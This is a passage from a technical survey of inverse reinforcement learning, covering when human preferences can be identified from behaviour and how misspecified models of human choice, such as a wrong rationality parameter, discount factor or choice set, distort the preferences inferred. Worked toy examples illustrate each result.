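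An observer can also watch the agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, if the two environments have sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors. In the town with 100 junctions, requiring the rewards to be the same in both environments gives 300 equations for 200 unknown state values. If the driver at the church turns right 95% of the time once the new link opens, the right-hand road itself must be better than the left-hand one by 3, as it is for the first driver.

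In practice, the environments have to differ enough to change behaviour measurably. If the link took only one in a hundred of the cars that turn right, the first driver's value of turning right would rise by just 0.09, and a small error in measuring her behaviour could hide the change. Her preferences must also stay the same while the roads change. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh had earlier explored how an observer could resolve the ambiguity by choosing the environments. Rawat and Rust call the chance to run such experiments a luxury.

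Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others, show that a deadline can provide similar evidence without an experiment. As time runs out, the agent's behaviour changes although her reward function does not. An observer can then separate present rewards from future ones by comparing her last decisions with earlier ones, if the observer knows how much she values the final outcome and she has enough different ways to reach each state.

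An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on the state can partly check that assumption. Such a reward function has one unknown per state, so it cannot fit every policy. Cao and colleagues use this to test the assumption, which is false if no set of state values makes the implied reward the same for every action.

Asking people to compare pieces of behaviour can also resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length, including single steps, identify the reward of every possible step if the answers follow the Boltzmann rule. The driver could compare taking the right-hand road alone with not driving, which would separate that road's reward from the reward of the last stretch. Comparing whole journeys from the same starting point would not separate the two.

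### Which tastes go together

An observer who studies a population must also find out which tastes go together. Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, traces the usual models to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people choose the option they value most, even if they cannot say numerically how much they value it. Researchers have mostly estimated such models from choices between two options.

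Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices cannot reveal how people's tastes for different options are correlated. They assume that the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution across the population. For any such distribution over three or more options, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pairwise choice.

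Suppose tuna, salmon and egg sushi are equally popular on average. Then in any pair, half of people prefer each option, however tastes for the three are correlated. If those tastes are independent and vary equally, each kind is the favourite of a third of people. But if each person likes tuna and salmon almost equally, egg is the favourite of about half, and tuna and salmon of about a quarter each.

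Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that rankings of three options identify every average and correlation in the model, apart from a common shift and scale that affect no choice. With three options, the model has four free numbers. Pairwise choices give only three independent probabilities, which is too few to determine them. The six possible rankings give five, which suggests why rankings work. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

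In simulations with random correlations and equal average utilities, models predicted a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others. A model trained on choices among three items was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% when trained on pairs and 50% for a logit model. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the model trained on choices among three beat the logit model by at most two percentage points, because average popularity explained most choices.

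The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For the best two-item sushi menu, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The model trained on choices among three items picked ordinary tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item that appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on that menu.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

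The results so far assume that the observer knows how preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this assumption as a separate difficulty, because the true link between preferences and actions is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer that link too.

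A *planner* links preferences to behaviour. It is a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it includes all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Many pairs fit the traveller's mornings. In the table, a negative β means that the traveller picks the worse option more often.

| Planner | Preferences | Share of A, $4 toll | Share of A, $2 toll |
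|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | Dislikes tolls, would pay $0.29 to save a minute | 75% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | Dislikes tolls, would pay $0.35 to save a minute | 75% | 5% |
| Boltzmann, β = −1 | Dislikes tolls, would pay $0.51 to save a minute | 75% | 96% |
| Boltzmann, β = −1 | Likes tolls and delays, with a minute worth $0.29 | 75% | 29% |
| Fixed habit | Any | 75% | 75% |

If the toll fell to $2 and the traveller took A on 29% of mornings, two rows would still fit the choices observed. The traveller either dislikes tolls and delays and usually chooses well, or likes both and usually chooses badly. Both rows predict the same choices at any toll and travel time, so changing these further could not show which row is correct.

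Armstrong and Mindermann go further in their first theorem, proving that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. This holds because the planner can ignore R and always output π. For example, such a planner can make the traveller take A on 75% of mornings at one toll and 29% at another, whatever the traveller wants. Watching the agent in more environments therefore does not help, unlike in Cao and colleagues' result, where the planner is known.

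Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- A planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
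- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

For a driver who always turns left, these mean that she wants nothing, that she wants to do exactly what she does, or that she hates everything she does. None of them would help anyone who wanted to assist her. Yet each is nearly as simple as any pair that fits:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that produces π.
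2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives π.
3. Add a few lines that turn π into one of the degenerate pairs.

If the shortest program has a million bits and the additions take 200, a degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. By a similar argument, reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the traveller who likes tolls and chooses badly, produces a pair about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore gives no principled reason to prefer one to the other.

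The intended pair, which people would recognise as a sensible account of someone's wishes and mistakes, is probably much more complex than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. A sensible account must specify how strong each bias is, for example how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine and for chocolate. Behaviour alone does not reveal this, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Participants in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

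The proofs also depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the added steps are short. But if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, adding only 20 bits makes the pair about a million times less probable. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour the intended pair over its reverse, or the reverse over the intended pair, depending on the language. This weakens the claim that simplicity cannot distinguish the two, but it does not make simplicity a good guide to preferences, because the choice of language has nothing to do with what the person wants.

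Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when the measure also includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would still allow mixtures of them.

### Can other evidence settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which concern what people want or how rational they are and cannot be established by observation alone. They point out that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions.

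Assuming that the traveller picks the better route more often than not rules out every negative β, but not a traveller who wants to do exactly what they do each morning. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that the same few things matter every day, such as dollars and minutes at fixed rates. If errors also follow the Boltzmann rule, the shares at two tolls are enough to determine β and v. A share of 75% at $4 and 29% at $2 fits only β = 1 and v ≈ 0.29. This result is consistent with the theorem because the assumptions did not come from the traveller's behaviour.

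More varied choices can also help an observer who accepts a model of how people choose. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people whose intuition and deliberation both affect every choice. Choices between two options cannot isolate the deliberate ranking, but adding choices among three can. In that model, a new option always improves the relative odds of the option that deliberation ranks highest. If someone's deliberate favourite is fruit, her odds of choosing fruit over cake rise when crisps join the menu. An observer who doubts the model has no reason to treat that rise as evidence of her deliberate ranking.

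Looking inside the agent provides a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, the code could show which she wanted, because one version would stay in if it estimated her chance of winning at above one half, and the other if it estimated it at below one half.

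This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents which quantity. The evidence could still be valuable, because it can distinguish between explanations that no outward behaviour could. But using it still requires an assumption, now about what the brain's signals mean.

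An observer could ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is also an action. It counts as evidence only if the observer assumes that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth. This assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time, and most observers would accept it more readily than an assumption about how the brain represents a hand of poker.

### How each kind of method handles the ambiguity

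An observer using a derived algorithm can work out from the likelihood which reward functions the data cannot separate. The two accounts of the driver at the church assign the same probability to any given record of her old trips, so their relative probability after applying Bayes' rule is the same as in the prior. A posterior distribution over reward functions would show both accounts.

A heuristic rule picks one of the two accounts without showing that the behaviour fits both. The margin between left and right is 6 under both accounts, so a margin rule can separate them only by its penalty on large rewards. The sizes of the four rewards add up to 37 for the first driver (5 + 2 + 10 + 20) and 36 for the second (5 + 11 + 10 + 10), so with a penalty like Ng and Russell's, the rule would choose the second driver's rewards. If the first driver's rewards were the true ones, the observer would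 make the wrong prediction about the new link because of a difference of 1 that has nothing to do with the driver's behaviour.

A derived algorithm can also hide the ambiguity if it reports only the most probable reward function. With a Laplacian prior, it would choose the second account for the same reason. But the observer can see the prior, try another and see the answer change. A positive β also makes explicit the assumption that excludes a driver who wants the opposite and chooses badly. A margin rule makes the same assumption by requiring the observed action to score higher than the alternatives, but an observer could use the rule without noticing the assumption.

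## Errors that follow from a wrong model of the person

Every inference about someone's preferences relies on a model of how that person chooses, and no such model is exactly right. The resulting errors are hard to notice because an observer can compare predicted actions with real ones but cannot see the preferences.

### Good predictions and wrong preferences

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a disutility of 1, or wait, which has none. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. The observer knows the disutility of work and wants to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

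A fully rational Alice would do the work on the first day if R were above 1 and never do it otherwise. Steinhardt and Evans first ran Bayesian inference with a model in which she chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. After she had waited six days, the inference gave high confidence that R was below 1, meaning that the paper was not worth the effort to her. When she then did the work, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the delay and the work together only as very noisy behaviour.

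They then allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits too much weight. Suppose, for example, that Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, the reward arrives two days after the work, and R is 4. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 ≈ 0.33 to her, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when not working is worth 0. With discounting in the model, the inference never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Both models can explain six days of waiting, but only the one with discounting suggests that she would welcome help getting started.

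Mistakes about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk.

Inferring preferences is especially risky when people follow long plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all of them, but a small error about her plan could bring the accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts best would then give the wrong preferences. A model that included the goal might still predict better, because the details of her work could reveal its purpose. But Steinhardt and Evans reply that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism. They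 give the example of language models that ignored grammatical structure and predicted the next word better than models built on it.

Paul Christiano makes a more general argument with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable account of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a machine with a perfect model of Alice could only put off the paper just as she does. To do better, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so he calls the model of errors "the main affair".

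Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. His argument shows that accurate prediction is not enough, but not how accurate a model of mistakes has to be.

### Which deviations are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which deviations from a behavioural model do no harm. They treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer assumes f, but the person really follows a different function g. If her true reward function is R*, an observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*) and infers a reward function R′ for which

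f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust* to g if the inferred reward function R′ is always equivalent to the true one, R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies in the given MDP, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Under either standard, inference with f must also recover an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and g must never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

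They prove that f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. The person's deviation is therefore harmless only if she acts as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences. This gives the following results for the three standard models:

| Assumed model | Deviations that preserve the best policies | Deviations that preserve the order of all policies |
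|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values | Any in which she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

In symbols, the condition for the Boltzmann rule in the middle column is that π(a | s) > 0 for every action and

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q*(s, a)

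A driver who takes the better road 60% of the time, however much better it is, meets this condition. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule would misjudge how strongly the driver prefers one road to another but would still recommend the right route.

A driver who follows the maximum-entropy model may not meet the condition. Suppose one road leads directly to her destination, while another forks into two paths that are each worse than the direct road by 0.1. The fork raises the soft value of its road by log 2 ≈ 0.69, so she takes that road 64% of the time. An observer who assumed ordinary Q-values would wrongly conclude that the forked road was better.

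### The traveller under other values of β

A wrong β has the same effect as a change of scale, so it preserves the order of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if an expert's β differs from the assumed one, the expert's shortfall by the learner's standard grows at most with the square of the relative error. The bound is therefore 25 times smaller for a 10% error than for a 50% error.

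For the traveller who took the free route A on three mornings and the toll route B on one, we fixed the scale by counting a dollar as one unit of utility. A wrong β therefore distorts v, the value of a minute. Setting the predicted share of A to three quarters gives

v = 0.40 − ln 3 / (10β)

| Assumed β | Inferred v | Predicted share of A if the toll falls to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.04 | 65% |
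| 0.5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.1% |

With β = 0.25, the model predicts that someone who places no value on time would take A on 73% of mornings, just to avoid the toll. The traveller took A slightly more often than that, so the observer would conclude that the traveller enjoys delays a little.

All five estimates are below 0.40, so each implies that A is the better route at a $4 toll, as the theorem leads us to expect. At a $2 toll, however, the first two imply that A is better and the other three imply that B is. Skalse and Abate's result covers only the environment in which the observer watched the traveller.

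### Models that are almost right

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model does not guarantee nearly correct preferences. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are roughly unrelated.

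Suppose that, for every reward function, the person's policy is within a distance δ of the one the model predicts. The inferred reward function is then sure to be within ε of the true one only if, for all pairs of reward functions,

distance(R₁, R₂) > ε implies distance(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ

The condition requires preferences more than ε apart to produce behaviour more than δ apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model meets it for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, so neither meets it.

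When a preference is weak, a small error in the model of choice can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose one traveller values A 2 cents more than B, and another values B 2 cents more than A. With β = 1, the first takes A on 50.5% of mornings and the second on 49.5%, so a deviation of one percentage point from the model is enough to make one look like the other. Considering only large rewards does not remove the problem, because large rewards can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

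This result is less serious than it sounds because the distance ignores how strong preferences are. Mistaking one traveller for the other would cost either of them only 2 cents a morning, as long as the routes stayed the same.

A wrong discount factor, γ, can cause larger errors. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly the right order of policies. In 2024, they proved that for all three standard models, if rewards are unrestricted, a wrong γ cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, however close it is to the true γ.

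Suppose a driver can reach her destination directly or through a junction. Suppose also that her reward for driving to the junction rises by 0.9x and her reward for the road after it falls by x. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, the two changes cancel, so her behaviour cannot reveal x. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.89 would find that the changes raise the value of the route through the junction by 0.9x − 0.89x = 0.01x. If x were 1,000, this would add 10 to the route's value and could easily reverse the observer's recommendation.

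Few drivers have preferences like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem. If x is at most 20, the error in this example is at most 0.2. But estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. If the observer assumed 0.6 instead of 0.9, an x of 20 would change the value of the route by 6, as much as the difference between turning left and right at the church.

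Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. Two reward functions fitted the same behaviour on the road that usually leads to the bridge. An observer who wrongly thought the road always led to the diversion would value the road at −5 under one reward function and −14 under the other.

### A worst case and a reassuring bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for reward functions with unknown parameters θ, assuming that the data identify a single value of θ. They measure error in the behavioural model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and error in the inferred preferences by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

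In the worst case, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a large error in the preferences inferred from her actions. For any record of continuous actions and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person whose policy differs from the model by less than any chosen amount and whose most likely actions are exactly those recorded. The squared error in her inferred preferences is still more than half of the maximum possible.

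In a simple version, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether she prefers low or high settings. She prefers low ones, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. An observer who sees only a setting of 1 will infer that she likes high settings. Because the interval is so narrow, her policy as a whole barely differs from the observer's model of her. The bias in this example falls exactly where the observer happened to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

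For less contrived cases, they prove that the expected squared error is bounded:

E‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence between the person's policy and the model]

θ′ is the estimate and θ* is the true value. The divergence is averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. Because the left side is a squared error, reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value halves the upper bound on the error.

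The bound requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a natural counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

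They also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor:

KL divergence ≤ 2|A| r_max |γ′ − γ*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, r_max is the largest reward, γ′ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the person's own. The bound goes to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500.

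Skalse and Abate object that few real problems have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. They also note that two reward functions with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible, because assuming a unique best fit rules out the pairs of reward functions that their proofs rely on.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support their optimism for small problems. On three 8-by-4 grids, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant, dangerous goal worth 3. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave the future too little weight. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually with the size of the bias.

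Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. As the researchers mixed more of the human policy into a model of near-optimal play, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. The experiment had only one unknown number, so it cannot show whether inference would degrade as gently with dozens of unknown preferences.

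Even in small problems, assuming the wrong kind of model can harm inference more than the bias itself does. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested several simulated biases in *Human irrationality* (2021). When the observer knew the type of bias, the quality of inference varied moderately between biases. When the observer instead assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, the loss was far larger than that variation. In one example, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because she could not see a better one farther away. The observer inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

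### Overestimating how reliably people choose

Researchers often set β to 1 or some other convenient value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), find that setting it too high is especially harmful, because the observer then gives the person's mistakes too much weight as evidence of their preferences.

Suppose again that the traveller's v is either 0.20 or 0.60 and that both are equally likely at first. After the four mornings, the odds in favour of 0.20 are exp(4β) to 1. The observer would be 73% sure of 0.20 if they assumed β = 0.25, 98% sure if they assumed β = 1 and 99.97% sure if they assumed β = 2. If the traveller really had v = 0.60 and β = 0.25, three mornings on A and one on B would still occur 13% of the time, and an observer who assumed a high β would then be almost certain of the wrong answer.

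Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a β that is too low over one that is too high, because a low β makes the observer more cautious. They also argue that a low β is harmless if the person never errs, because the true reward function then has the highest likelihood whatever β is, but this is not true in general. A traveller with v = 0.20 who never errs always takes A, and under the Boltzmann rule the likelihood of those choices is highest at the lowest v the observer allows. A low β also works better with a prior that keeps estimates within a plausible range. Without one, the low β of 0.25 led to a negative estimate of the traveller's value of time.

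They tested their approach on simulated grids where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. To estimate β, they gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five responses to each function. They then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β did much better than β = 1 for very noisy people, and about as well as the true β.

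For people with systematic biases, a fitted β helped when they were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Inference with a fitted β often did much worse than inference with the correct model of the bias. When simulated people had a discount factor of only 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, but it fitted about equally well under every candidate reward function, so its good predictions did not reveal their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this problem.

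Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less informative when they were reliable.

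This was a small study, and it relied on telling people what to want during calibration. That is easy with coloured squares but much harder with, say, career choices.

### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she does not notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she considered both would infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

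Such an error can reverse an inference. If route B was closed on the three mornings when the traveller took A, only the trip on B was a real choice. The probability that v is 0.20 should then be 12%, while an observer who didn't know about the closures would put it at 98%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who always picked the best option available to them on four 20-by-20 grids. They compared robots that knew the person's options with robots that had a wrong list of them. The table shows the average loss of true reward from using the wrong list, over 24 cases of each kind. For comparison, reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

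| The robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's plan often stayed the same. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7, about half of the row's total. These happened when the person had only bad options and chose the least bad, which was the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

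The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's options with the robot's list turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version and the person would make the same choice from either set. They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since leaving some out while adding others did the most damage.

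Random lists may not resemble real mistakes, so they also tested a plausible mistake. The simulated person assumed she had to finish at the goal, while the robot thought she could also have stopped elsewhere. The best route avoided lava and never reached the goal. She therefore demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava, and the robot's misreading of it led to a loss of 0.67.

### Near-duplicate options

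Even with the right list of options, the Boltzmann rule can go wrong if some options are nearly the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with 80 people recruited online, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path around an obstacle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw two more good paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path.

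If all the paths on the right are equally good, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the share choosing the left falls to 23%. It actually fell to 41%. Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, predicted no change from 47.5%. It divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are:

P(a) ∝ exp(r(a)) / Σ similarity(a, b)

The sum runs over all options b, including a itself. With three identical paths on the right, each has a third of its usual weight, so together they count as one path. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from LESS's. But the second group had only 37 people, so the study cannot show that LESS is exactly right.

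An observer who applied the Boltzmann rule to the second group's choices would infer that the left path was 0.73 units of utility better than each right path. But the first group's choices suggest that people slightly preferred the right path, by 0.10 units.

In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when the observer used the model that had generated the behaviour. When the demonstrations came from LESS, an observer using the Boltzmann rule learned too little from routes with many similar alternatives and too much from unusual ones.

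Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. To compute the likelihood, the program had to compare each demonstration with a random sample of other movements. In a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule across samples of 10 to 100 movements, but there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When the program combined several demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent for the smallest samples. The researchers did not know the participants' true preferences, so they could measure only consistency.

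### Whether heuristic rules escape the problem

A margin rule is also subject to these errors, even though it has no β and no stated model of mistakes. Ng and Russell's inequalities require every observed action to be optimal, so they assume a person who never deviates from optimal choice. They also depend on γ and the transition probabilities, which can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate's results concern behavioural models rather than algorithms, so they apply however an algorithm chooses among the reward functions that fit.

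Relaxing the inequalities introduces a margin that works much like β. For the traveller, requiring the chosen route to be better by $1 gave v = 0.30, and requiring $2 gave v = 0.20. The Boltzmann model gives the same values for this record with β ≈ 1.1 and β ≈ 0.55 respectively. Someone who picks a margin is in effect deciding how reliable the traveller is, perhaps without realising it.

Hand-set weights can also contain hidden assumptions about which options a person noticed. If a recommender system counts an ignored post as a rejection, its designers have assumed that the user saw it. Someone who scrolled past too quickly to read the post did not reject it, just as the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts did not reject them.

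Feature matching avoids the problem as long as nobody treats its weights as preferences, but it copies the person's mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a game-theoretic version by Syed and Schapire that may outperform the person it learns from. That method assumes the observer already knows which features are good and which are bad, which is itself an assumption about what the person wants.

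Some rules of thumb limit the damage from a wrong model, such as deliberately choosing a low β or fitting β to people who do not follow the Boltzmann rule. Both adjust an explicit model, so an observer can check them against choices where the person's goal is known.

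## Models of people who are mistaken, biased or still learning

An observer who expects people to make systematic mistakes can include those mistakes in the behavioural model and infer them together with the preferences. The observer can then conclude that a person wanted something she did not choose. Inferring both is harder, because the observer has to estimate more unknowns from the same behaviour.

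### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds such a model for a person looking for lunch in a small town. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one example, she walks most of the way to the café and then turns into one of the doughnut shops. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, and someone who only wanted the café would have kept walking.

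The model describes a person by five unknowns:

- the utility of each place to eat
- her beliefs about which places are open
- the strength k of her hyperbolic discounting, which divides any utility d steps away by 1 + kd
- a noise parameter that plays the role of β
- her type, which says whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own future choices

A *naive* person plans as if she will always weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts that she will be tempted later.

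Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 9 at once and −5 a step later, and a meal at the café is worth 2 at once and 10 a step later. At the start, the person is three steps from the nearer doughnut shop and six from the café. The doughnut is worth 9/4 − 5/5 = 1.25 to her and the café 2/7 + 10/8 ≈ 1.54, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the second doughnut shop and three from the café, the doughnut is worth 9/2 − 5/3 ≈ 2.83 and the café 2/4 + 10/5 = 2.5, so a naive person goes into the shop. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee this and take a route that avoids the shop, even if it were a step longer.

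Evans and colleagues infer the unknowns by computing how probable the observed route is under each combination of values and applying Bayes' rule. For the woman who turned off at the last moment, they conclude that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut.

The inferred values can also depend on one another. A sophisticated person takes a detour to the café that passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The detour suggests that she likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

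In another example, a person eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. The 59% figure depends on defining her preference as the utility she would assign without discounting. That definition treats her view from a distance as what she really wants and her view at the shop door as temptation, a normative assumption that could not be confirmed by observing any route she takes.

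Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them her earlier visits to the café. These judges rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. Another 71 people were not given this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

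When 50 people saw the three lunches, 54% inferred that she preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges shows only that people find an inference sensible, and they could be making the same mistakes as the model.

### A traveller who may not have known about the toll road

If the traveller did not know about toll route B on the three mornings they took route A, only the fourth morning's choice is evidence about v, just as if route B had been closed on those three mornings. With β = 1 and both values of v equally likely at first, the probability that v is 0.60 rather than 0.20 is then 0.88.

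The observer usually won't know what the traveller knew, so they have to consider both possibilities. The table gives the probability of the four choices in each case.

| | v = 0.20 | v = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about route B all along | 0.081 | 0.0015 |
| Learned of it just before the fourth morning | 0.119 | 0.881 |

An observer who is certain that the traveller knew gives v = 0.60 a probability of 2%. If the observer allows a 1% chance that the traveller did not know, the probability rises to 11%. A 10% chance raises it to 51%, and a 50% chance to 81%. An informed traveller with v = 0.60 is so unlikely to make the three trips on A that, if v is 0.60, ignorance is the best explanation for them even when the observer gives it only a small chance.

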